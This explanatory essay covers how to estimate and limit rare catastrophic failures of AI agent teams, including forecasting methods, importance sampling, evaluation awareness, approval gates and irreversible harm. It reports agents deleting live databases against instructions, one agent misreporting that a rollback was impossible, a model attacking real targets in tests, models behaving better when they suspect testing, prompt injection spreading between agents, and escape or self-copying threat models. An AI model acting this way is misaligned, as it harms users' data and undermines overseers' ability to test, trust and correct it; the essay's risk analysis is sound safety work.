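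Few companies can afford either. If each run of the job cost $1,000 in computing, 3,000 runs would cost $3 million. A company that spent $100,000 on 100 runs and saw no disaster could conclude only that the chance of disaster is below about 3% per job. If it later changed the model or the instructions, the team it used would no longer be the one it had tested.

### Forecasting from near-failures

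A test that records only whether an agent failed discards information about how likely it was to fail. One web page might make an agent follow a planted instruction once in 1,000 attempts, and another once in a billion. The agent would probably pass a single test on each page, even though the first page is far more dangerous.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this information to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test. They measure each input's elicitation probability, the chance that a single output sampled for that input shows a given behaviour. Researchers can estimate this probability by sampling many outputs. If the behaviour is producing one particular sentence, they can calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

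Much of the risk in deployment comes from the inputs with the highest elicitation probabilities. As with the largest loss in a heavy-tailed team, the highest value tends to rise as the number of inputs grows. The method forecasts this rise as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m test inputs.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. Higher scores mean greater risk.
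3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. The highest has an estimated share of 1/(m + 1) of inputs at or above it, and the tenth highest has 10/(m + 1).
4. Fit a straight line, log(share) = a × score + b, to these ten points.
5. Extend the line to a larger number of inputs, n. The score that one input in n reaches is −(log n + b)/a, and the matching probability is e^(−e^(−score)).

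The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of many draws approximately follows a Gumbel distribution. When it does, the logarithm of the share of draws above a given score falls in a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores behave this way, and they give reasons to expect it but no proof.

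Suppose the company tests 999 documents, and the fitted line gives an elicitation probability of 0.01% at the tenth-highest position and 0.1% at the highest. The corresponding scores are −2.22 and −1.93, so a is about −8.0 and b is about −22.4. For 100,000 documents, log n is 11.5, which gives a score of −1.36 and a probability of 2.1%.

| Documents | Score that one document reaches | Elicitation probability |
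|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.64 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | −1.36 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.07 | 5.4% |

An ordinary test would probably miss this risk. An agent that read each of the ten riskiest test documents once would have only a 0.3% chance of failing on at least one of them. Among 100,000 documents, the riskiest 1% would have about a 40% chance of causing at least one failure, although the worst single document has only a 2.1% chance.

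### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on up to 100,000 differently worded requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of these tests, the behaviour they looked for was the model producing one fixed harmful sentence. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

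They also forecast the highest elicitation probability in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 requests, using test sets of 100 to 1,000. These forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, was too low 72% of the time.

The average error for the highest probability was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, so some of the misses must have been very large. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% missed by well over 1,000-fold on average. A company relying on such a forecast would need a safety margin much larger than tenfold.

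In another experiment, closer to agents' work, Jones and colleagues wrote roughly 100,000 sets of standing instructions for AI assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They gave a model multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by five percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. However, a model's choice of answer is much easier to measure than harmful action over a long job.

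In all these tests, the deployment was at most 1,000 times as large as the test set, and both came from the same source. The method doesn't account for attackers who change their approach after seeing how the model responds.

### Sampling from a less safe version

Forecasting requires accurate elicitation probabilities, which take many samples to measure when failures are rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a test with one output per request can miss. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the models' safety training. For each request, they compared 10,000 random samples with the single output a model produces when it always picks the most likely next word.

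| Model | Requests with a harmful likeliest-word output | Requests with a harmful output in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of this increase could come from mistakes by the language model that judged the outputs. If it wrongly marked one safe output in 10,000 as harmful on average, a set of 10,000 safe outputs would have a 63% chance of including at least one false alarm. Measuring rarer failures therefore requires a more accurate judge. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make errors.

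To avoid taking so many samples, they use importance sampling. They deliberately create a less safe version of the model, sample from that, and then correct for the change. For each output, the correction is a weight:

weight = (probability under the original model) / (probability under the less safe version)

To estimate the original model's failure rate, the company can average the weights across all samples, counting each safe output as zero. Suppose the original model produces a harmful output once in 10,000 samples and the less safe version does so 20% of the time. In 500 samples, the less safe version produces about 100 harmful outputs, with an average weight of 1/2,000. Adding up the weights and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct rate. If the company instead took 500 samples from the original model, it would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful output.

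Angell and colleagues create the less safe version by activation steering. They calculate the average difference between the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then add a multiple of that difference to its activity while it runs. They also keep the altered version close to the original, for example by switching back after the first few words. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

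Importance sampling can still miss a failure. If the less safe version readily deletes files but almost never leaks passwords, the samples may contain no leaks even though the original model sometimes produces them. The estimate will then usually be too low, but if a leak does appear in the samples, its enormous weight could make the estimate far too high.

An estimate that is accurate for one wording of a request may also not apply to another. When Angell and colleagues had a model rephrase requests without trying to defeat safety training, the chance of a harmful output often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance rose from less than one in a million to 19% under the worst of 25 rewordings. A company therefore needs estimates for many inputs, which importance sampling makes more practical because each estimate takes fewer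 samples.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026; not the Yang who studied problem-solving teams) has since estimated the probabilities of much rarer events. The method trains a copy of the model to make the event more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original, instead of steering the model. For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in 100 million, this took less than 1/800 of the computing needed for plain sampling, even with training included.

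Yang and colleagues chose small models and simple events, such as a particular word appearing in up to 50 words or word fragments, so that they could calculate the true probabilities by another method and check the estimates. Nobody has such a check for the probability that a team of agents destroys a customer database.

### Why forecasts can be too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyse what goes wrong when researchers extend Jones and colleagues' straight line. They divide the error for the highest score in a deployment into these parts:

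forecast − actual score = noise + curvature − missing inputs + a remainder

The noise comes from chance differences in which inputs the test includes. Its distribution has the same shape for every model and differs only in scale. With ten scores, the noise makes forecasts slightly too high on average, because the riskiest test inputs tend to be rarer than the method assumes.

The curvature term appears when the true tail isn't straight. The forecast is too low if risk rises faster than the line among rare inputs, and too high if it rises more slowly.

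The most dangerous error for a company comes from inputs that are missing from the test. Suppose one document in 10,000 contains a new type of attack. A test of 1,000 documents has a 90% chance of including none, while a deployment of 100,000 includes about ten. If the test includes none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary documents. Extending the line can then estimate how dangerous the worst ordinary document is likely to be, but not how the model responds to the attack. Drawing the line more accurately would not help if responses to ordinary documents carry no information about responses to the attack.

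Schwarzer and Niekum checked the forecasts on real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic. They used 11 models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters and measured the probability that a reply began with an offensive word. For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the true highest probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast. Forecasts were not consistently more or less accurate for larger models.

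This result is harsher than the one Jones and colleagues reported, but the tests differed. Schwarzer and Niekum used only 44 test prompts, and the range of 5 to 246 uses the worst deployment size for each model. In a separate analysis with 5,000 test prompts, their average forecast was too high for four of five measures, which included the length and toxicity of replies. Forecasts can therefore be too low or too high, and a company can't correct them all by adding the same margin.

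### Training models to have predictable tails

Schwarzer and Niekum address this problem by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They fit the line to the test set, measure how badly it predicts the highest scores in the deployment, and adjust the model to reduce that error.

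A model could make the forecast more accurate by becoming more dangerous, for example by raising its risk scores in testing until they match a bad deployment. In one experiment, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of failure on new inputs rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum's main method therefore allows only adjustments that would lower an individual risk score.

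They tested it on a game in which a small model had to keep a password secret. A few prompts were much stronger attacks than the rest, and small test sets usually contained none of them. Their training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold, making a typical error roughly eight times smaller. Training the model only to lower its risk reduced the squared error less than sixfold.

However, the main method also lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, which left almost no risk to forecast. A version designed to change the model as little as possible is a better test of whether training can make a real risk predictable. It reduced the forecast's squared error 4.4-fold in a harder version of the password game and 3.2-fold on the toxic prompts. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of toxic prompts.

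The method has only worked on models with up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. Some early training runs ruined the models, which then answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A model might also learn to lower its measured score without becoming safer, perhaps by revealing the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in one model, using 8,064 longer replies from the original version and as many from the trained version. The original leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained version in none.

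### From one model to a team

A company could apply Jones and colleagues' method to a team by treating each job as one input and measuring the chance that the team causes a disaster on it. This would be very expensive. Running 1,000 jobs 100 times each with a team of 100 agents would take 10 million agent runs, and the company still couldn't measure a probability much below 1% for any one job.

It would take less compute to test one agent on many documents and then work out what happens when a team reads them. In the earlier example, the riskiest of 100,000 documents had an elicitation probability of 2.1%. If one subagent reads it, that subagent probably won't be compromised. If the orchestrator copies it into the instructions of all 100 subagents, each one produces its own output, so about two will be compromised on average, and the chance that at least one is compromised is almost 90%.

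A document with an elicitation probability of 50% would compromise about half the agents that read it. Extending the line in the example suggests that only about one document in 100 billion is that dangerous. But an attacker can write such a document on purpose, and the test set lacks documents of that kind. The forecast would therefore give the company false confidence about the mass failures it most needs to avoid.

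Messages between agents create a similar problem. A single-agent test contains no messages from other compromised agents, but in a large team such messages could become common as soon as an outbreak starts. In the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum drew test prompts only from the mildest type of attack and deployment prompts from the others. The untrained model's squared forecast error more than quadrupled. Training on the same mismatch corrected most of this error, but only because they had examples of the stronger attacks.

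Importance sampling also becomes harder in a team because the weights multiply. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies, but they outline an extension to conversations that multiplies the weights from every turn. In a team, researchers would have to multiply the weights from every agent whose behaviour they altered. Suppose altering one agent increases the estimate's variance enough to require 10% more samples. Altering 100 independent agents would then require 1.1^100, or almost 14,000, times as many.

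A company could alter one agent at a time and let the others behave normally. This would be a good way to study outbreaks that start with a single failure, but it would rarely reveal disasters that require several agents to fail separately. Yang and colleagues found a similar difficulty when an event required three particular words. At best, their method reduced computing 35-fold when the words had to appear in order and 11-fold when any order counted. Those events were also less rare than the single words, which limited the possible reduction.

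Both methods of importance sampling need access to the model's internal workings, which a company that rents a closed model doesn't have. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that causing many severe failures on purpose can be dangerous even in a test. A team of deliberately unsafe agents with working tools would need very strong isolation.

### When models suspect a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real work. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its reasoning showed it suspected a test, and in 39% when it didn't. Tests would underestimate the danger in real use if suspicion caused this difference, but an obviously dangerous task could make a model both more suspicious and more careful. In one episode, a model that suspected a test carried out a hazardous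 task because it guessed the evaluators wanted it done.

The effect can also go the other way. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises other experiments, where the effect of awareness varied in size and direction between models. In one of them, adding or removing a model's stated suspicion of being tested had little or no effect on its answers.

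A model can also mistake reality for a test. In the AISI tests of July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to believe that nothing is real.

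Good behaviour is weaker evidence when a model suspects it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026, LessWrong) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little or no indication of how the model's behaviour changed, so readers can't tell how far to adjust the other results.

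Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in a random 43% of tests and always behaves well in those. Then 3,000 clean tests provide only as much evidence as 1,710. The upper bound on its failure rate in real work rises from 0.1% to about 0.18%, and the upper bound on the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 agent runs rises from 63% to 83%. If the model instead recognises the particular tests that would otherwise lead it to misbehave, it could pass three million tests as easily as 3,000, and the company would learn nothing about how it behaves in similar situations in real work.

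Removing runs in which an agent suspects a test isn't reliable, because the suspicion may not be visible. *SayDo* found no sign of it in summaries of Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning, although cheema notes that Anthropic's investigations rank that model among its most aware. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening. In a team, one agent that suspects a test could also tell the others, so the whole team might behave unusually well in the same run.

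Tests can still help a company choose between models. OpenAI found that models with better test results also tended to behave better in real use, even though the rates differed. A company also needs records of real jobs to estimate the disaster rate itself. These jobs count as trials under the rule of three and don't rely on a simulation. But it would take 3,000 real jobs without a disaster to bring the upper bound down to 0.1%, and any disaster during those jobs would do real harm.

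## When the harm cannot be undone

Averaging across runs lets gains in some runs offset a loss in another. That makes sense only if the other runs happen. If a disaster closes a company, the company also loses the profit it would have made from later jobs.

### When one loss ends the process

Suppose the code-repair company is worth $20 million and earns $1,000 from each job, but one job in 100,000 ends in a disaster that destroys the company and everything it has earned. On the first job, the mean loss from disaster is $20 million divided by 100,000, or $200, so the job seems to be worth $800. Over 100,000 jobs, the gain would be $80 million only if the company could lose $20 million, keep operating and be able to lose $20 million again.

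A real company has to survive every job. Its chance of surviving n jobs is (1 − 0.00001)^n. For 100,000 jobs, that is 37%, so the chance of ruin is 63%.

| Jobs | Chance of survival | Value if it survives | Mean value | Median value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% | $30 million | $27 million | $30 million |
| 50,000 | 61% | $70 million | $42 million | $70 million |
| 100,000 | 37% | $120 million | $44 million | $0 |
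| 300,000 | 5% | $320 million | $16 million | $0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | $1,020 million | $46,000 | $0 |

The mean value peaks at 80,000 jobs. By then a surviving company is worth $100 million, so a one-in-100,000 chance of losing it all costs $1,000 on average, which cancels the profit from the next job. The median falls to zero earlier, at about 69,000 jobs. An investor with small stakes in thousands of such companies might care only about the mean, but the owner of one company shouldn't.

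Larger teams can reach a high chance of ruin in fewer jobs. If each agent independently has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing the disaster on each job, a team of 100 reaches a 63% chance of ruin after 1,000 jobs, and a team of 1,000 reaches it after 100. If the agents always failed together, either team would take 100,000 jobs to reach 63%.

To keep the chance of ruin over 100,000 jobs below 1%, the company would need a risk of about one in ten million per job. By the rule of three, testing for a risk that low directly would take about 30 million trials without a ruinous failure.

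Repeated exposure doesn't make ruin inevitable if the risk keeps falling fast enough. A constant 1% risk each year adds up to 63% over a century, but if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never reaches 2%. A company that improves its safeguards after each near miss could reduce its risk this way, as long as its first serious failure doesn't ruin it.

### Recoverable, costly and irreversible harm

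Harm is recoverable if the company can restore what it lost, hard to reverse if replacing the loss takes a lot of money or work, and irreversible if no later repair or compensation can undo it. The same action can cause any of these kinds of harm, depending on the circumstances. Deleting a database is a nuisance if there is a good backup, but it could put the company out of business if there isn't.

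In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr. Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes. The database held records on more than 1,000 executives. The agent wrongly reported that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and it worked.

A similar failure in April 2026 was much harder to repair. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, describes how an agent deleted the live data of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The whole episode took nine seconds. The agent ran into a problem with login details while working in a test environment, and decided to delete a storage volume, guessing this would affect only the test environment. But the volume held the live database and its backups, and the cloud provider, Railway, deleted everything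 after one request.

The most recent separate backup was three months old. PocketOS began rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while its customers did emergency work by hand. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* described data from recent months as only partly recoverable. A later report described a successful recovery, but the company couldn't have counted on that when it saw the empty database.

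In a third case, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server erased a finished season and months of editing. The deleted files are gone, but if the original footage survives, editors can cut the season again at a cost.

| Incident | Agents | Could people undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|
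| Database on Replit, 2025 | One | Yes, with a rollback |
| PocketOS, 2026 | One | Eventually, according to a later report |
| Television season | One, reportedly | Not the deletion, but editors can redo the work |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Hundreds | Not the disclosure of private code |

Only the Hugging Face attack involved a team, and it produced the clearest irreversible harm, since nobody can make copied code secret again. But irreversible harm isn't always severe, and the disclosure of that code may matter less than three months of missing bookings would have.

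These cases show that a single agent can destroy data, but they don't show how often this happens, because reporters cover disasters and ignore uneventful jobs. A larger team adds to this risk mainly by adding agents that can take a destructive action or persuade another agent to take it.

### Why detection and repair may not be enough

Banks prepare for a bad year by holding capital, which is money that can absorb losses. Nagaraj and Lee argue that nothing similar exists for irreversible harm from agents. Cash that could cover a wrong trade can't make a stolen dataset private again. They conclude that companies have to make such harm impossible in advance, because detection and repair come too late.

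Their proof divides safeguards into three groups. Review catches harmful actions, reversibility repairs the damage, and prevention takes an action away from the agent altogether. They assume that review and reversibility can reduce ordinary losses to almost nothing but have no effect on catastrophic ones. If a catastrophe costs at least θ and happens with probability p, then the expected shortfall over the worst share w of runs is at least

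θ × p/w

as long as p is no larger than w. In their example, a catastrophe costs at least $50,000 and happens in about 0.59% of runs. It therefore makes up 59% of the worst 1% of runs, and those runs cost nearly $30,000 on average even if all of the other losses are zero. The simulated figure is higher, about $148,000, because many catastrophes cost far more than the minimum. The company in the example accepts only $2,500, so no amount of review or repair is enough.

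A designer can make this calculation before building anything, because it needs only estimates of how often catastrophes would happen and how much they would cost. When Nagaraj and Lee searched for the cheapest acceptable set of safeguards, prevention had to cover about 99% of the catastrophic risk, even though they assumed it cost four times as much per unit as review. The prices and probabilities are illustrative, so the 99% doesn't apply to any real system.

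They also show why a limit on the chance of catastrophe per session can be falsely reassuring. In their simulation, with review alone, catastrophes occur in about 0.066% of sessions. That rate would satisfy a limit of one in 1,000, but at a million sessions a year it would mean about 660 catastrophes.

A later version of the argument concerns monitors that watch agents as they work. If catastrophic actions occur at a constant rate Λ and take no time to complete, the chance of at least one by time T is

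1 − e^(−ΛT)

This formula doesn't include the number of monitors or how fast they react, because a monitor detects the action only when it happens, and by then the harm has already occurred. Removing the agent's ability to take the action does lower Λ.

### Approval gates and delayed execution

All of this assumes that review can't intercept the catastrophic action. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if review blocks a share q of such actions, only 1 − q of the catastrophic risk remains, and review can partly replace prevention. In their example, a gate would have to block at least 98.3% of catastrophic actions to reduce the simulated $148,000 to $2,500.

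Three reviewers who each independently missed one bad action in five would meet that standard, because all three would miss only 0.8% of bad actions. But if 3% of catastrophic actions look harmless to every reviewer, no number of reviewers would meet it.

Nagaraj and Lee count some gates as prevention rather than review. In their terms, a gate is review if a monitor must first flag the action as suspicious before approval is requested. It is prevention if every action of a certain kind needs confirmation or has to wait, because the delay is part of how the system works. Their conclusion is therefore less sweeping than it sounds, since much of what a company would ordinarily call human review can work against irreversible harm, provided the action can't go ahead without it.

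In the PocketOS incident, Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, so a monitor that noticed the request a second later would have been too late to stop it. A mandatory confirmation might have prevented the loss, as might a rule that kept deleted volumes for a few days before erasing them.

How much harm a monitor can prevent also depends on how long the action takes. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. If the deletions ran at a steady pace, a monitor that stopped the agent after ten seconds would have saved about 90% of the files. The same monitor would have saved nothing at PocketOS, where one request deleted everything.

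Delaying an irreversible action prevents harm only if someone monitoring the agents notices the problem and cancels the action before the delay ends. Suppose the time until someone notices follows an exponential distribution with a mean of six hours. The problem would then go unnoticed through a one-hour delay 85% of the time, but through a 24-hour delay only 1.8% of the time.

Approval gates also become less reliable when people have to use them constantly. If 100 subagents each make 20 requests during a job, reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take a person almost 17 hours. Most people would start approving without reading. Requiring approval only for deletions, payments and changes to the live service might leave 20 requests, which would take ten minutes to review.

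Disclosure is harder to guard against than deletion. A company can easily delay a deletion for a day, but an agent that searches the web sends out information all the time, and a single web request can contain a password. Delaying every request would make the agent useless. Nagaraj and Lee's argument is therefore strongest for secrets, where the safest approach is to keep them out of the agent's reach.

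### What each safeguard changes

Safeguards reduce different parts of the risk, and several that are useful against ordinary losses do little against ruin.

| Safeguard | What it changes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer outside documents per job | Lowers each agent's chance of being compromised, p | The damage a compromised agent can do |
| Different models, especially for monitors | Weakens common causes | Inputs that mislead every model |
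| Separate groups, files and messages | Lowers the reproduction number, R | Failures that start in each group |
| Narrow permissions | Cap the severity of a failure | Harm within the permitted actions |
| Delays and separate backups | Make some harm reversible | Disclosed secrets and completed payments |

Suppose ten of the 100 subagents have deployment rights, each of the ten has a 0.1% chance of being compromised, and any that is compromised permanently destroys customer records. The chance of this loss is 1.0% per job. Halving the exposures cuts it to 0.5%. Leaving only one subagent with deployment rights cuts it to 0.1%, as does keeping all ten and adding a gate that stops 90% of destructive changes.

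Together, the three measures reduce the chance of disaster to 0.005% per job. Over 1,000 jobs, the chance falls from almost 100% to 4.9%. That is a large improvement, but 4.9% is probably still too high for a loss the company can't survive. If no agent has deployment rights, this route to disaster disappears.

These reductions multiply only if the safeguards fail independently. An agent that finds an administrator's password might get past both the permission limits and the approval gate. Compromise spreading between agents can also reduce the benefit. If R is 0.9, an outbreak in a large team involves ten agents on average, so the one subagent with deployment rights could have close to a 1% chance of being compromised instead of 0.1%. Narrow permissions therefore work best when that subagent doesn't take instructions from the others.

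Mixing models can increase the risk when one compromised agent is enough to cause irreversible harm, because each added model may bring its own flaws. Diversity helps more among the monitors, which need to catch what the workers miss. Anderson recommends always running monitors on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from another model family. Using a different model is already common, but using a different family is less so.

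Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests show the danger of relying on one safeguard. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic acknowledges that these tests had depended largely on how the test environment was configured. After agents took unintended actions outside that environment, Anthropic concluded that it also needed explicit limits in the instructions, checks that the environment was sealed, and monitoring that could intervene in real time.

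Explicit instructions are the weakest of these safeguards when the harm is irreversible. The PocketOS agent broke rules it had been given, according to its own later account, and Techzine concludes that rules in a prompt aren't enforceable controls. A password that allows reading a database but not deleting it protects the data whether or not the agent follows its instructions.

Reid and colleagues recommend that an organisation first work out how far its authority extends. They describe three situations, in which one organisation governs every agent, several agree on rules for a shared system, or agents meet on the open internet with nobody in overall charge. The organisation can then choose enforceable controls, decide whether to deploy the agents at all, and monitor them afterwards.

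The code-repair company is in the easiest of these positions because it controls all 101 agents. It can put approval checkpoints in the harness, the software that turns a model's outputs into actions, and it can stop the whole team. But it doesn't control everything the agents use. PocketOS presumably couldn't change how Railway handled deletions, although it could have kept a recent backup with another provider. So a company should check which irreversible actions its own software and its suppliers allow.

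Reid and colleagues also warn that agents can overwhelm human oversight before people can intervene, and that some oversight methods depend on properties of current models that may not last. Nagaraj and Lee suggest keeping a register of agents, ranked by how many steps each takes without a human check, how reversible its actions are and how much it can reach. They also suggest repeating the safety review whenever the underlying model changes. Most companies would probably benefit more from first listing the irreversible actions than from estimating a probability for every agent.

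### Many copies turning at once

The same reasoning applies to catastrophes that affect far more than one company. Anderson argues that a large group of agents could be dangerous even if none of them has a lasting hidden goal. A situation that makes one copy of a model misaligned may do the same to many others, and Anderson calls the result a "sudden turn". Many arguments about catastrophic risk from AI instead concern a model that pursues a lasting hidden goal in every situation while behaving well enough to avoid suspicion.

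He describes two ways this could happen. Misaligned ideas could spread from agent to agent, as some may have done during the Hugging Face attack. Or many agents could encounter the same trigger in a shared environment, such as the single code repository that all of an AI developer's agents work in. The trigger could be a planted backdoor or an idea the model is unusually susceptible to. The agents wouldn't need to plan anything beforehand or even know about each other.

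If Anderson is right, showing that a model has no consistent hidden goal isn't enough to show that it is safe. Each copy could pass every ordinary test because none of the tests contains the trigger. Anderson considers such failures less dangerous than scheming by a group of agents, since agents without a plan are less likely to hide their actions or time them well. But he thinks AI developers and outside evaluators underestimate these failures.

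He also expects groups that form without permission to have more ambitious goals than typical agents. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more resources, so it has more reason to recruit others. If agents in the group pick up new goals, ambitious goals may spread further for the same reason. If developers shut down the groups they find, those that remain will tend to be persistent and hard to detect.

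This part of the argument is more speculative. The Hugging Face agents looked for help when they were stuck and replaced their message board after losing it, but their goal was only to pass a test. Anderson accepts that the evidence is mixed and that nobody knows whether ambitious goals spread more easily than modest ones.

To cause a catastrophe, even a large number of agents that misbehave in correlated ways would also need access to something that could cause irreversible harm on a huge scale, and their actions would have to add up. If a thousand agents each cheat on a separate task, the result may be little more than a thousand small harms, but they could do much more harm if they each weakened the same security system.

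### Anthropic's assessment of present risk

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers this kind of danger. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Anthropic later attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The assessment covers Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model that the company uses internally and doesn't plan to release.

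The report defines risk as the expected catastrophic harm remaining after safeguards. This is a mean, but it counts only catastrophes, so the benefits of ordinary use can't offset them. Anthropic divides the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that appears across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each, it considers how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would cause, and how much of that harm the safeguards would fail to stop.

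Anthropic thinks severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, because it would probably have shown up in training, testing or internal use. It also expects little harm from misalignment limited to particular situations, but with less confidence. Both judgements rely on the claim that current models are bad at hiding misaligned reasoning and actions. If that claim is wrong, the failure to find misalignment is much weaker evidence that there is none.

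Anthropic expects its safeguards against reversible threats to work through four steps. A misaligned model would probably make several attempts, some would happen where Anthropic monitors, the monitors would notice at least one, and staff would then stop the harm. Even if each step held 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones had held, all four would hold only about 66% of the time.

More attempts make detection more likely, but detection helps prevent harm only if staff have time to respond between attempts. A sudden turn by many agents would leave them less time. If one agent makes 100 attempts over 100 days and staff respond within an hour of the first, they can prevent the other 99. If 100 agents each make one attempt in the same ten minutes, a response an hour later would prevent none of them.

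The irreversible threats that worry Anthropic most are a model copying itself to outside computers and a hidden group of agents continuing to run inside the company. Anthropic expects to detect and contain both. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) is not convinced that the company could reliably stop a model from escaping, and sees no good reason to assume it could limit the harm afterwards. He also points out that Anthropic noticed intrusions into real websites during its own tests only after events at OpenAI prompted a review.

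Mowshowitz also doubts that misalignment is much less dangerous when it depends on the situation. A model might misbehave only when it has a lot to gain or is confident that nobody is testing it, and tests would then miss the cases that matter. He still agrees that present risk is "low" and considers hidden abilities in current models unlikely.

Anderson similarly finds Anthropic's assessment of present risk broadly reasonable but thinks the report underestimates the chance of many agents failing together in critical places. He expects many of the report's arguments to weaken as models improve and developers train them to work in groups. The disagreement is therefore more about how long those arguments will hold than about how dangerous the models were in mid-2026. The "low" rating has no number attached, so outsiders can't calculate what it would mean over thousands of uses.

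### Arguing from extremes nobody has seen

When a catastrophe has never happened, one response is to base decisions on the fact that nobody can rule it out. The economist Martin Weitzman formalized this idea in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Limited data leave people uncertain about how widely outcomes vary. Weitzman showed that this uncertainty can produce a heavy tail even if outcomes actually follow a bell curve. Under common economic assumptions, the expected loss from the worst outcomes then has no upper limit.

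A simplified example shows how. Suppose a catastrophe halves everything people can consume, and may halve it again several times. An extra dollar matters more to people who have less, and in one standard model its value quadruples with each halving. If exactly one halving has a 50% chance, two have 25% and three have 12.5%, the contributions to the expected value of that dollar are

0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 16 + 0.125 × 64 + … = 2 + 4 + 8 + …

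The sum grows without limit because each further step is half as likely but four times as important. Taken literally, this result would mean that people should give up almost anything to reduce such a risk slightly.

In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Taleb, Read and colleagues argue that repeated exposure to even a small risk of ruin eventually leads to ruin, so ordinary comparisons of costs and benefits don't work for such risks. They think anyone who wants to take an action that could cause global ruin should have to show that it is safe. They don't apply this rule to local harm, which other people can survive and learn from. By their standard, a company losing its database is an ordinary risk, but agents that could spread beyond anyone's control might call for the stricter rule.

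The main objection to Weitzman's result is that it depends on a part of the distribution for which there is no data. In the example above, the total is about 2,000 if we stop at ten halvings and about two million if we stop at 20, and no observation can show which cut-off is right. If each further halving were less than a quarter as likely as the one before, the total would be finite without any cut-off. William Nordhaus, another economist, argued in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that Weitzman's conclusion holds only under restrictive conditions.

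A thin tail is also an assumption, and a long record without disasters does little to justify it. But when the tail is uncertain, it makes more sense to try several plausible assumptions than to treat the most alarming one as established. If a safeguard looks worthwhile under all of them, the company or government can adopt it without knowing which is right.

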